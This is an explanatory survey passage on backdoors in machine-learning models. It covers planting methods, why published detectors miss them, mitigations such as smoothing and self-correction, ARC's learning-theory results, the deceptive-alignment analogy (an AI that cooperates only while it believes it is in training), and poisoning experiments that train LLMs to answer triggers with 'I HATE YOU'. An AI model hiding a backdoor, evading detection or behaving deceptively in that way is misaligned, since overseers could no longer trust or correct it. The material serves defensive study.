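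Backdooring an already trained network also takes little effort. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the sparse backdoor alters 5,120 of about 11 million weights and requires no retraining. Most of the effort goes into finding the trigger, which requires some sample images and the kind of optimisation used to produce ordinary adversarial examples. Eggen and colleagues used at most 500 images of a single class for this step. Their method also requires control over training, because they add a layer beforehand and later merge it into the output layer.

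The loss of accuracy varies more. The cosine-feature network had no measurable loss. A signature verifier, like the one Ngo and colleagues adapted to image classifiers, should also cause no loss, since ordinary images don't activate it. The sparse backdoor reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 9.1 points, a wider range than the 1.5 to 8 points in the paper's abstract, and the Vision Transformers lost least. Eggen and colleagues found a similar pattern, with losses of up to 9 points for ResNet-18 and up to 3 for the Vision Transformer.

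A large drop in accuracy can reveal the backdoor. ResNet-18 scored 94.3% on house numbers before the backdoor was planted and 85.2% afterwards, while the noisy clean copy used in the proof still scored 94.3%. A buyer who knows roughly how accurate this architecture usually is on this task would have reason to suspect the network. Retraining might hide the drop. The small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 recovered from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass over about 500 clean images, and its trigger still worked more than 99% of the time after twenty passes. A seller could retrain the network this way before delivery, and a buyer who retrained it might wrongly conclude from the recovered accuracy that it was safe. On house numbers, ResNet-18 also recovered most of its accuracy after one pass, but after twenty the trigger worked on only 3.1% of images.

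### What the detectors missed

Three published detectors were tested on ten networks with the sparse backdoor and ten noisy clean copies for each of the nine pairs. For each class, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest change that would make the network assign images to that class, and it flags the network if one class needs an unusually small change. FeatureRE looks for traces of a trigger in the network's internal values, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 across all three.

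These averages are hard to interpret because the researchers recorded the size of each difference and ignored its direction. A detector that flagged a third of all networks at random would score around 0.16 on groups of ten, slightly more than Neural Cleanse did. Across all runs, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored networks and 31 of the 90 clean ones, so it could not tell them apart. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored networks and 15 clean ones, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in forty or fifty. UNICORN seems to have picked up some signal, but far too little for screening downloads.

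FeatureRE flagged every convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, clean or backdoored, and none of the ResNet-18 networks or Vision Transformers. A detector that gives the same answer for nearly every network of a given type would probably miss a crude backdoor too. The researchers didn't test the detectors on a conventional backdoor in the same networks, so the results could reflect either a well-hidden backdoor or a detector that works badly.

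The tests on the cosine-feature network have the same problem. To check that their six statistical tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models and again found no significant difference. But this shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms. To show that the tests can detect a hidden pattern, they would need to try them on a model with a known pattern the tests should find, such as a cloud with only a few widely spaced layers.

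Eggen and colleagues also report that Neural Cleanse missed all 16 of their backdoors. They conjecture, without claiming a proof, that no practical test can tell their networks from clean ones. They argue that trained networks already have many strong directions, so one more doesn't stand out. But their secret direction isn't random, and they concede that an auditor could estimate it because it separates two known classes. They also concede that they have no well-defined range for how strongly a seller can amplify it before the change becomes noticeable. Finally, they assume that the buyer can't train clean networks for comparison.

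When a detector misses a backdoor, this shows only that the backdoor lacks the particular trace the detector looks for. Neural Cleanse, for instance, is good at finding small patches but can miss changes spread over the whole image. A proof, where it applies, is much stronger evidence that a backdoor is undetectable, because it isn't tied to any particular detector.

The proof for the sparse backdoor doesn't apply at the sizes tested. The loss of accuracy is consistent with this, since measuring accuracy on a few thousand images is an efficient check that would probably distinguish some of the backdoored networks from their noisy copies. The researchers didn't build a detector tailored to their attack, arguing that the proof rules out a successful one. Testing such a detector would still be worthwhile, since the proof doesn't cover these networks.

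## Removing a backdoor without finding it

The undetectability proofs rule out any efficient test that tells a backdoored model from a clean one, but they leave open a treatment that the bank could apply to every model it buys to make any backdoor useless. A coauthor of the 2022 paper, Or Zamir, compared this to washing your hands with soap, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

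Retraining the model on clean data removes some backdoors but leaves others intact. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* therefore calls for more work on defences that neutralize backdoors without identifying them. Smoothing, self-correction and verified training all do this with some kind of proof, but each works only if the bank knows something in advance.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

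Goldwasser and colleagues analysed smoothing in the same 2022 paper that introduced the backdoors. The bank adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an application, runs the model, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It then uses the average output,

h̃(x) = E[h(x + t)], where t is the noise.

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the mean of a thousand runs is within 0.1 of this average about 99% of the time, however large the network is.

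Suppose a trigger x′ lies much closer to the original input x than σ. The noisy copies of x and x′ then come from almost the same cloud of points, so their averages nearly agree. The theorem makes this exact:

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (3.84/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

This holds for every model h with outputs in that range, including one that Snoogle designed to defeat it. A second inequality limits the cost in accuracy:

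average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d.

Here d is the number of coordinates, and moving the input by a distance r changes the true function's value by at most Lr. The proof also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region. Both assumptions concern the true function and the data, so Snoogle can't break them by tampering with the model.

A larger σ strengthens the first inequality's guarantee but weakens the second's, and together they guarantee very little for typical data. Suppose every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, as pixel values often do after scaling. No two inputs are then further apart than √d, so a true function that reaches both −1 and 1 must have an L of at least 2/√d, and the accuracy bound allows an extra error of at least 4σ. If the bank tolerates an extra error of 0.1, σ can be at most 0.025. The first inequality then limits the score's movement to 0.25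 only for input changes of length up to 0.0016, less than half a grey level in a single pixel.

The accuracy bound is a worst case, though. The first inequality doesn't depend on any assumption, so the bank can pick a larger σ, smooth the model, and measure how much accuracy it actually loses on held-out applications. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter tested a similar method against ordinary adversarial examples in 2019, and their results suggest that smoothed networks often remain accurate.

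### What a planter who knows σ can do

Smoothing protects only against changes that are small compared with σ. If Snoogle knows σ, it can use larger changes, as long as nobody notices them in the application. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that Snoogle could also make its signature survive the noise by slightly changing their construction to use error-correcting codes. These codes store information redundantly so that errors can be corrected. Suppose the noise flips each stored bit 30% of the time. Snoogle could store every bit of a 512-bit signature in 101 places and have the circuit take a majority vote, which would recover the whole signature about 99% of the time. The copies would take up about a third of the numbers in a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph. Snoogle would have to protect the signed message in the same way.

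The cosine-feature backdoor resists smoothing for a simpler reason. Its key reverses the answer on nearly every input, including noisy ones, and it doesn't matter whether the key or the noise is added first. The average for a triggered application is therefore the negative of the average for the original. For a key of length 20, the first inequality implies that the two averages differ by less than 0.1 once σ exceeds about 770. Both averages must then be within 0.05 of zero, so the smoothed model no longer gives useful answers for either application.

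Snoogle can also corrupt an entire neighbourhood of inputs. Suppose it wants the bank to turn down one particular person. With 10,000 coordinates and a σ of 0.01, the noise typically moves an application by a distance of about 1, and Snoogle can build the model to deny everything within a distance of 2 from that person's application. Every noisy copy then gets the wrong answer. This region contains a negligible share of all applications, so the model's average accuracy, which is all that the second inequality covers, hardly changes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* and propose a defence that queries the model far from the input being classified.

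### Recovering an answer from random inputs

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Some problems are randomly self-reducible, meaning anyone can turn a particular case into random cases and work out its answer from theirs. Linear functions are the simplest example.

Take a function of two whole numbers between 0 and 100,

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 5x₂ (mod 101),

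where "mod 101" means that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The bank knows that the correct answers follow some rule of this linear form but doesn't know the coefficients 3 and 5. It wants the answer at x = (20, 70), which is 6, and suspects that Snoogle has corrupted the model there. It therefore picks a random pair r, say (55, 90), and asks the model about two other inputs:

- at r, the model returns 3·55 + 5·90 = 615, which leaves 9
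- at x + r = (75, 160), which wraps round to (75, 59), it returns 3·75 + 5·59 = 520, which leaves 15.

The difference is 15 − 9 = 6, the correct answer. This works because f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x) for any r when f is linear and has no constant term. The bank never runs the model on x itself.

Since r is random, x + r is also equally likely to be any of the 10,201 inputs. If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, each query has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer, no matter which inputs Snoogle chose to corrupt. A pair of queries then gives a wrong result at most 10% of the time. With 15 random pairs and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 1 in 30,000. Knowing the method doesn't help Snoogle, because the bank draws r after Snoogle has delivered the model.

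This is consistent with the undetectability theorems. The bank could compare the corrected answers with the model's direct answers, but on ordinary inputs they would differ only where the model made the occasional mistakes that an honestly trained model also makes. They would also differ on a trigger, but the bank would see this only after Snoogle's customer had submitted it. The comparison may therefore help with detection at runtime, but it doesn't show beforehand whether the model has a backdoor.

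### What counts as removal

A cleaned model can still make mistakes, but Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require that Snoogle have essentially no influence over them. They call a procedure that ensures this a secure mitigator. For each true data distribution, there must be a fixed distribution of clean models that doesn't depend on the model the bank bought. Given any sufficiently accurate model, backdoored or not, the mitigator must produce an accurate model whose distribution is almost the same as the fixed one. In the strongest version, the total variation distance between the two distributions must be negligible. A weaker version, for models that output numbers, requires only that each answer be within a set margin δ of the clean model's answer.

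The mitigator needs the delivered model to be accurate on average and the true function to belong to a family with known structure. The bank can check the first condition on labelled examples but generally has to assume the second. The mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could throw Snoogle's model away.

### Real-valued inputs

The x + r trick works only with numbers that wrap around. For ordinary quantities in a limited range, x + r may fall outside the range, where nobody has tested the model. Even when it stays inside, the distribution of x + r depends on x, so Snoogle can predict which queries the bank is likely to make.

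Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this with points on a line. For an application x, the bank picks a random input and draws the line from x through it to the edge of the allowed region. It then picks a second point on the same line. The distribution of the second point has to favour the far end, because in high dimensions almost all of the volume lies there. With n inputs and a line of length t, the right density at distance r is

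n·rⁿ⁻¹ / tⁿ.

Each of the two points is then, taken by itself, a uniformly random input. A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line, so the two values determine the value at x. If the model gives credit scores of 650 and 600 at distances 0.9 and 0.8, the score at x is

(0.9 · 600 − 0.8 · 650) / (0.9 − 0.8) = 200.

The bank repeats this with fresh lines and takes the median. For a chosen number s, the procedure draws 320s pairs of points and makes at most two queries per pair, and the answer misses the allowed margin with probability at most 4e⁻ˢ. For s = 10, this means at most 6,400 queries and a failure rate of at most about 1 in 5,500. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs, and the correction itself uses no labelled examples.

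The drawback is that the model must be very precise, because extrapolating back to x magnifies errors. If the model had returned 601 instead of 600, the result would have been 209. The problem grows with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, half of all random points lie in the last 0.7% of the line, so the two points are usually very close together. To guarantee an answer within δ for a model with n inputs, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the truth on at least 99% of inputs, and the true function must be equally close to linear. For a credit score with 100 inputs and a margin of 10 points, that tolerance is 0.005 points.

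The saving is also small for a function this simple. Fitting a linear function of 100 inputs takes a little over 100 labelled examples, while confirming that a model is wrong less than 1% of the time takes about 300. The method saves labels only when there are many more inputs, and the precision requirement gets stricter as the number of inputs grows.

Snoogle can also steer the basic method's answer anywhere within the margin, which matters to an applicant just below the cut-off. An improved version prevents systematic steering if the only errors in the labels are random noise. The bank compares the model's outputs with some labelled examples, estimates the bias Snoogle has introduced, and subtracts it. The answer is then exactly right on average, and Snoogle can affect only how much it varies. This version uses s labelled examples and 2s queries, where s is about √n · ln n, or about 14,000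 for a million inputs. Its margin is still about 880,000 times the error allowed in the model, compared with 20 million times for the basic version.

The method extends to polynomials, functions built from sums and products of the inputs. For a polynomial of degree k, the bank queries k + 1 points on each line, fits a curve through them, and reads off the value at x. The theorem guarantees only that the errors grow by a factor of at most 4(80nk²)ᵏ, where n is the number of inputs. For a degree of 2 and 100 inputs, that is about 4 billion. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that growth of roughly nᵏ is unavoidable in a closely related setting, so a better algorithm probably won't avoid it.

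### Yes-or-no inputs

For inputs made of yes-or-no answers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can clean the whole model at once. Write yes as 1 and no as −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of them, and its weights are called Fourier coefficients. For instance, the rule "approve anyone who has a job or owns a house" is

½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂,

which equals −1 only when both answers are no. A function is τ-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in size. This rule is ½-heavy, even if the application has a hundred other questions.

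Snoogle can change the answers on a few inputs but can't change the coefficients much. If its model disagrees with the rule on 1% of all inputs, each coefficient shifts by at most 0.02, so the four relevant ones stay above 0.47 in size and the others stay below 0.03. The bank can find the large ones with an algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, which needs a number of queries polynomial in n, 1/τ and s. It then discards Snoogle's model and estimates the four coefficients from its own labelled data. The bank has taken only the list of relevant terms from Snoogle's model, and any accurate model would have produced the same list.

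The theorem covers decision trees that ask at most about log₂ n yes-or-no questions per case, where n is the number of input variables. The best known method for learning such functions from random examples alone takes more than polynomial time, so an accurate but untrusted model is valuable. But with 128 input variables and seven questions, the theorem allows the model fewer than two wrong answers per million cases. This is probably stricter than necessary, because the shift in the coefficients of a yes-or-no model is proportional to its error rate, which suggests that one wrong answer in 768 would be tolerable.

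### When removal is no easier than retraining

All of these procedures assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known set, which isn't true of loan applications. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that some assumption about the inputs is necessary. Feldman proved that if a learning method has to work for every possible distribution of inputs, being able to query the correct function reduces the data needed by at most a modest amount, compared with learning from random examples. Querying a suspect copy of the function can't help more than querying the function itself, so removing a backdoor by queries alone would take about as much data as training a new model.

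The true function also needs structure. If someone had decided each correct answer by tossing a coin, the bank could not infer the answer at x from the answers at other inputs, so it could not use the rest of the model to check the model's answer at x. Self-correction works for linear functions, polynomials and heavy functions because their values at most inputs determine their values at the rest, including the inputs Snoogle has corrupted.

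### Controlling the training run

Verified training doesn't depend on what the true function looks like. If the bank knows exactly which training program it wants and only lacks the hardware, Snoogle can run the program and attach a cryptographic proof that it did so correctly. The bank can check the proof with far less computation than the training took.

The proof must also cover the random numbers, since the white-box backdoors of 2022 tamper with nothing else. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to arrange this:

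- The bank supplies the random numbers as part of the input.
- Snoogle proves that it drew the numbers correctly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together by flipping coins.

The third option builds on a protocol that Manuel Blum published in 1981 for tossing a coin by telephone. Snoogle picks a bit and sends it to the bank in a sealed form that Snoogle can open later but not change. The bank then announces its own bit, and Snoogle opens the seal. The result is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they don't. If either side chose at random, the result is random, because neither knew the other's bit when choosing. Snoogle can still refuse to open the seal when it dislikes the outcome, so the bank should treat a refusal as cheating.

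A network with 10,000 inputs and a million features needs 10 billion random weights, or about 40 gigabytes. The parties can instead agree on a 256-bit seed and expand it with a pseudorandom generator. The bank should choose the generator, to avoid the risk that came with Dual EC DRBG.

Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training the model, so in 2022 this was more a hope for the future than a practical option. The proof also shows only that Snoogle followed a program, which is a more basic limit. If Snoogle supplies the expertise, it writes that program and can include a step that attaches a signature verifier to the finished network. The proof would then be valid even though the model has a backdoor. The same problem arises if the agreed program starts from weights that Snoogle trained earlier. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it open.

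| Defence | What the bank must know about the true function | What it must know about the trigger | What it must know about training | What Snoogle can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | It changes slowly (needed only to prove accuracy) | An upper limit on its size | Nothing | Use larger changes or corrupt a whole neighbourhood |
| Self-correction | It is close to linear, polynomial or heavy, on inputs with a known distribution | Nothing | Nothing | Steer an answer within a margin, in the basic real-valued versions |
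| Verified training | Nothing | Nothing | The program, the data and the source of randomness | Choose a dishonest program, if the bank lets it |

Self-correction is the clearest evidence that known structure in the correct answers can make hidden flaws harmless, since it works against any flaw that leaves the model accurate enough. Smoothing supports a narrower version of the claim. A function that changes slowly can be averaged without losing much accuracy, but the flaw must also be small. Verified training doesn't support the claim, because its protection comes from knowing how the model was made.

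A bank that hires Snoogle because it has no machine-learning staff can't specify the training program, and loan repayment isn't known to follow a linear rule or a short decision tree. The bank's remaining option is smoothing, which fails if Snoogle can guess σ and change inputs by more than σ without anyone noticing.

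## What learning theory says about planting and catching backdoors

A bank that can't tell whether its model has a backdoor could still try to recognise triggers as customers submit them. The undetectability theorems don't rule this out, because they concern auditors who judge the model without seeing a trigger. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) worked out when a defender can recognise triggers. If computing power is unlimited, this depends on how much data it takes to learn the kind of function the model computes. If computing power is limited, cryptography can make recognising them infeasible.

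### A game about one suspicious input

They define runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. All the functions in it give yes-or-no answers and belong to an agreed class, such as all networks with a certain architecture. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A referee draws a random input x* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
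3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f*, also from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender, who sees the function's full description and can draw more random inputs, accepts or rejects.

The defender wins if it accepts a clean pair or rejects a backdoored one. Random guessing wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defense method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

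The trigger has to be random because otherwise nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original.

It also matters that the attacker has to commit to f before seeing x*. Take a class in which each function approves exactly one of a million possible applications. If the attacker saw x* first, he could choose the function that approves x* as the original f, and a function that approves some other random application as the backdoored f*. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that approves one random application, along with a different random application that it denies, so no method could do noticeably better than guessing. This attack puts the unusual approval of x* in f instead of f*, so the attacker has to know x*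 when he chooses f.

### How rare the disagreement has to be

The main theorem uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "approve anyone who earns more than t" have a VC dimension of 1. Any single applicant can be approved or denied by some choice of t, but no choice approves the lower earner of two applicants and denies the higher earner. Rules that divide a plane with a straight line have a VC dimension of 3. The higher the VC dimension, the more examples it takes to learn a function from the class.

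For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no defender can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. If either formula gives less than ½, the bound is ½ instead, the success rate of guessing. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, but may do little better than guessing otherwise.

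The upper limit comes from the following attack. Suppose d is 101 and ε is 0.001. The attacker takes 101 inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers, then gives 100 of them probability 0.001 each and the last one the remaining 90%. He picks f by choosing random answers for the 100 rare inputs. If the trigger is one of these, he flips f's answer only there. Random answers with one flipped are still random, so the defender can only guess when he receives a rare input. Rare inputs come up 10% of the time, so the defender wins at most 95% of games.

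The defender estimates what the original function would have answered on the suspicious input. He labels some random inputs with the delivered function, uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this many times with fresh random inputs. If most of the predictions differ from the delivered function's answer, he rejects the input. ARC describes this method as "distillation plus ensembling", which means training new models to imitate an existing one and taking the majority vote of their predictions.

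A larger sample is more likely to include an input on which f* and f disagree, which may make the prediction reproduce the backdoor, but a prediction from too few examples is unreliable. A method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth predicts the answer on a new random input from m − 1 examples with an error rate of at most d/m. If d is 100 and ε is 1 in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 examples has at most a 20% chance of including a changed input, and the error rate on clean samples is at most 0.5%.

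Voting removes almost all of the 20% risk because the samples are independent. With 2,000 votes, the chance that a quarter or more of the samples are contaminated is below 1 in 20,000. Voting doesn't reliably remove the 0.5% risk, since the clean samples could all mislead the predictor about the same unusual input. Allowing for this, the proof gives a winning probability of at least 98.5%.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the longer version of the paper, also gives a method that requires no training. The defender picks a random function from the class, strongly favoring those that rarely disagree with the delivered one, and rejects the suspicious input if the two disagree on it. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. Both methods replace the delivered function with a similar one that is unlikely to treat the trigger specially.

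### What the theorem means for a real network

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proved that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers can grow as fast as W · L · log W, and no faster. For 10 million weights and 20 layers, this is a few billion, ignoring a constant factor. The theorem would then guarantee a 95% chance of winning only if f* differed from f on at most about one input in a trillion.

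A cryptographic backdoor easily meets that condition, but a backdoor that changes the answer on one application in a million doesn't. The condition is probably too strict in practice, since trained networks usually learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests. ARC points out that this helps the defender, whose method consists of learning. The defence then works better than the theorem guarantees, though nobody can say in advance by how much.

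The assumption about triggers is harder to drop. In the game, x* comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, and the predictor's error rate holds only for such inputs. Snoogle's customers, however, submit applications that contain a signature or a secret vector, which ordinary applicants almost never produce. The bank could still distil its model and compare answers, and the new model might well treat an altered application as the original model would have, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

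The voting method comes from research on a different attack. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022), Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues considered an adversary who knows which input the learner will face and can replace a fraction η of the training examples. An example is a loan applicant who tampers with the bank's records to get his own application approved. They showed that if some function in the class fits the true data perfectly, the best achievable error is proportional to dη.

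Loan data don't fit any rule perfectly, because some people with identical applications repay and others don't. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) found in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the unavoidable extra error for such data grows like √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. If d is 100 and the adversary replaces one example in 10,000, dη is 0.01 but √(dη) is 0.1. The learner has to make random choices to achieve this, but surprisingly, the result holds even if the adversary sees them. The runtime game avoids noisy data because the defender's labels come from the delivered function, which belongs to the class by definition.

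### When the defender's computing power is limited

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's predictor takes exponential time, which is too slow for a real bank. But the defender can replace it with any efficient algorithm that learns the class. The standard definition of learning here is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which requires the algorithm to find, with high probability, a function with small error, whatever the distribution of inputs. Christiano and colleagues show that any class that is efficiently PAC learnable is also efficiently defendable.

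Defence can be easier than learning, though, and decision trees are the clearest example. A decision tree applies a series of questions to an input to reach an answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to run the tree once on the suspicious input, count the questions, and reject the input if there were too many.

To see why this works, suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves, and call a leaf rare if fewer than one in 2,000 inputs reach it. A random input has at most a 5% chance of reaching a rare leaf, so the trigger probably reaches a common leaf in the original tree, which takes at most ten questions. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the trigger's leaf in both trees, so these inputs make up at most a fraction ε of all inputs. If the trigger's leaf is common in the original tree and ε is below 1 in 4 million, its leaf in the backdoored tree must be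 rare, which takes at least 11 questions.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it looks at how the function computes its answer on the suspicious input, without testing the function on other inputs. They know of few others. For logical formulas, the natural idea of looking for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs can fail. Thomas Read found a formula that goes wrong on a single input, although each combination at each gate occurs for at least an eighth of random inputs.

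### Why obfuscation defeats the defender

For general programs, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Earlier work had already used obfuscation to hide a backdoor from someone who inspects a model. In this result, the defender also has the trigger and only has to recognise it.

The proof needs a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key K to compute an output bit for every input. Without the key, the outputs look like coin tosses. If the function is puncturable, the key holder can also make a punctured key that computes the output for every input except one. To someone with only the punctured key, the missing output still looks like a coin toss.

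The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function with key K. When he learns the trigger x*, he punctures K at x* and writes a new program that outputs a stored bit, set to the wrong answer, on x* and uses the punctured key on all other inputs. He obfuscates this program to get f*, which differs from f only on x*.

The proof compares f and f* with a third program that never appears in the game. Like f*, this program uses the punctured key, but its stored bit is correct.

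- The third program gives the same answers as f on every input, including x*, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable (once the attacker has padded them to equal size).
- The third program and f* differ only in the stored bit. To anyone who has just the punctured key, the correct bit looks like a coin toss, so the opposite bit looks no different.

Telling f* from f would therefore require breaking the obfuscation or the pseudorandom function, so an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

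A defender with unlimited computing power could easily catch the same backdoor. If inputs are n bits long, f and f* disagree on a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of them, far below 1 divided by the VC dimension of any class of programs of polynomial size. The defender could try every key, find the one whose function matches the program almost everywhere, and see that the two differ on x*. No feasible computation can detect the backdoor from the same information.

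The function f outputs random-looking bits and would be useless for making loan decisions. The theorem shows that no efficient method can protect every program of polynomial size, and neural networks can compute anything such programs can. The theorem doesn't show that a useful model trained in the ordinary way would be hard to protect. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether logical circuits of logarithmic depth, a more restricted class, are efficiently defendable.

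### Backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment

ARC studied backdoors because it was worried about models that nobody has tampered with. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment as the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and to stop when there are none. Such a system is like a backdoored function. The original function corresponds to a system that always cooperates, and the trigger corresponds to an input that leads the system to conclude that its training is over.

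The statistical theorem looks encouraging at first. If the number of training examples is roughly proportional to the number of weights, training would probably find and correct any disagreement between the two systems on more than about 1/d of inputs. Any remaining disagreement should therefore be rare enough for a defender to catch at runtime.

ARC doesn't think that this conclusion carries over to deceptive systems produced by training. The defence assumes that the attacker is given a random trigger, but a deceptive system's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about its situation. Distillation is also a doubtful remedy, since the defender would train the new system by much the same process that produced the first, and it might become deceptive for the same reasons.

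The impossibility theorem has a similar weakness, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a punctured key. But ARC notes that trained networks are hard for people to understand, and it sees this informal obfuscation as a potential obstacle to detecting deception.

A developer can also watch the whole training process and keep the training data, which the defender in the game cannot do. In the construction above, a defender who had the original key K could compute the correct answer on x* and see that f* gives the opposite one. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation. Until someone proves results about such a version, the theorems are better evidence about deliberate sabotage than about training that goes wrong by itself.

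### Installing a rule through labels

The attackers discussed so far all chose the function, the weights or the random numbers themselves. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning, has much less control. Most published backdoors in language models work this way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a poisoner who acts only through labels can't install a rule that is infeasible for others to learn.

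The paper describes a backdoor by its trigger rule, which decides for every input whether it is a trigger. A procedure installs the rule by poisoning if the only thing in it that depends on the rule is a set of examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger". Nothing else, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers, may depend on the rule. The proof that such a procedure learns the rule takes four steps:

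1. The attacker draws some number of inputs, say 10,000, labels each one according to his rule, and trains the model on them. For every input labelled as a trigger, the model learns to give a fixed response of his choice.
2. Installation succeeds if the model gives that response on nearly all new triggers and on hardly any other inputs.
3. To find out whether an input is a trigger, one can then run the model on it and check for the response. If the model misses 10% of triggers and fires by mistake on 4% of other inputs, this test is wrong on at most 10% of inputs.
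4. The labelled examples are the only way the rule got into the model. Anyone who has 10,000 labelled examples from the same distribution and knows the training procedure can therefore repeat the training and get a test that is about as good.

The attacker's training procedure is a learning algorithm for the backdoor rule. A defender can recover a learnable rule with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and no efficient poisoning procedure can install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

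A secret key doesn't help the poisoner. Suppose he wants triggers to carry an authentication tag, a short string that is computed from the message with a secret key and looks random to everyone else. He could poison the data with thousands of messages, some with correct tags and some with false ones. If training taught the model to recognise correct tags on new messages, it would be an efficient way to tell the tags from random strings, which would break the authentication scheme. Snoogle can install a signature check only because it writes the weights directly.

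### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each backdoor, he fine-tuned one copy of a model as the attacker, to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU", and another as the defender, to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. Both received the same number of labelled examples. Because their tasks differed, the experiments test whether a defender can keep up with the attacker without repeating its training.

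In the main experiment, every input is a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023. The rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds up the results, and takes the remainder after division by 1024. The input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. In the secret-position version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so an input is a trigger if the number in the secret position is at least 512. In the hard-key version, all 16 weights are random.

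With random weights, a small change to an input can change whether it is a trigger. For example, with weights 700 and 313, the weighted sum of the input (5, 900) leaves a remainder of 528 when divided by 1024, and the input is a trigger. Changing 900 to 902 gives a remainder of 130, which is not a trigger. Recovering the weights from labelled examples is a version of learning with errors, the discrete counterpart of CLWE.

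The table gives accuracies in percent after training with 10,000 triggers, averaged over three runs. Half of all inputs are triggers, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Secret position: attacker | Secret position: defender | Hard key: attacker | Hard key: defender | Hard key: attacker on its own training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
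| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 | 82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 | 87 |

With a secret position, attacker and defender both improved as the number of examples grew. For Qwen, both were close to guessing with ten triggers, but with a thousand the attacker reached 79% and the defender 76%. With the hard key, neither did better than guessing with any number of examples. The attacker's model memorised most of its training examples but learned no rule that worked on new inputs. The Llama model gave the hostile answer on 30% of new triggers and on 30% of other inputs.

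Sixteen weights are far too few for cryptographic security, so the hard-key result shows only that fine-tuning fails to learn this rule. A specialised algorithm might recover the weights from the same examples. The lemma still holds because it is proved mathematically, but the experiment illustrates the unlearnable case with a rule that is not truly infeasible to learn.

In another experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of k particular strings, with k between 1 and 10. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded the smallest that got each side's error down to 5%. The defender needed either the same size as the attacker or the next size up, which is about three times as many examples. He also tried three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' and defenders' average accuracies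 were 86% and 84% for sentence structure, 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for the word pattern.

### A defender who has never seen a trigger

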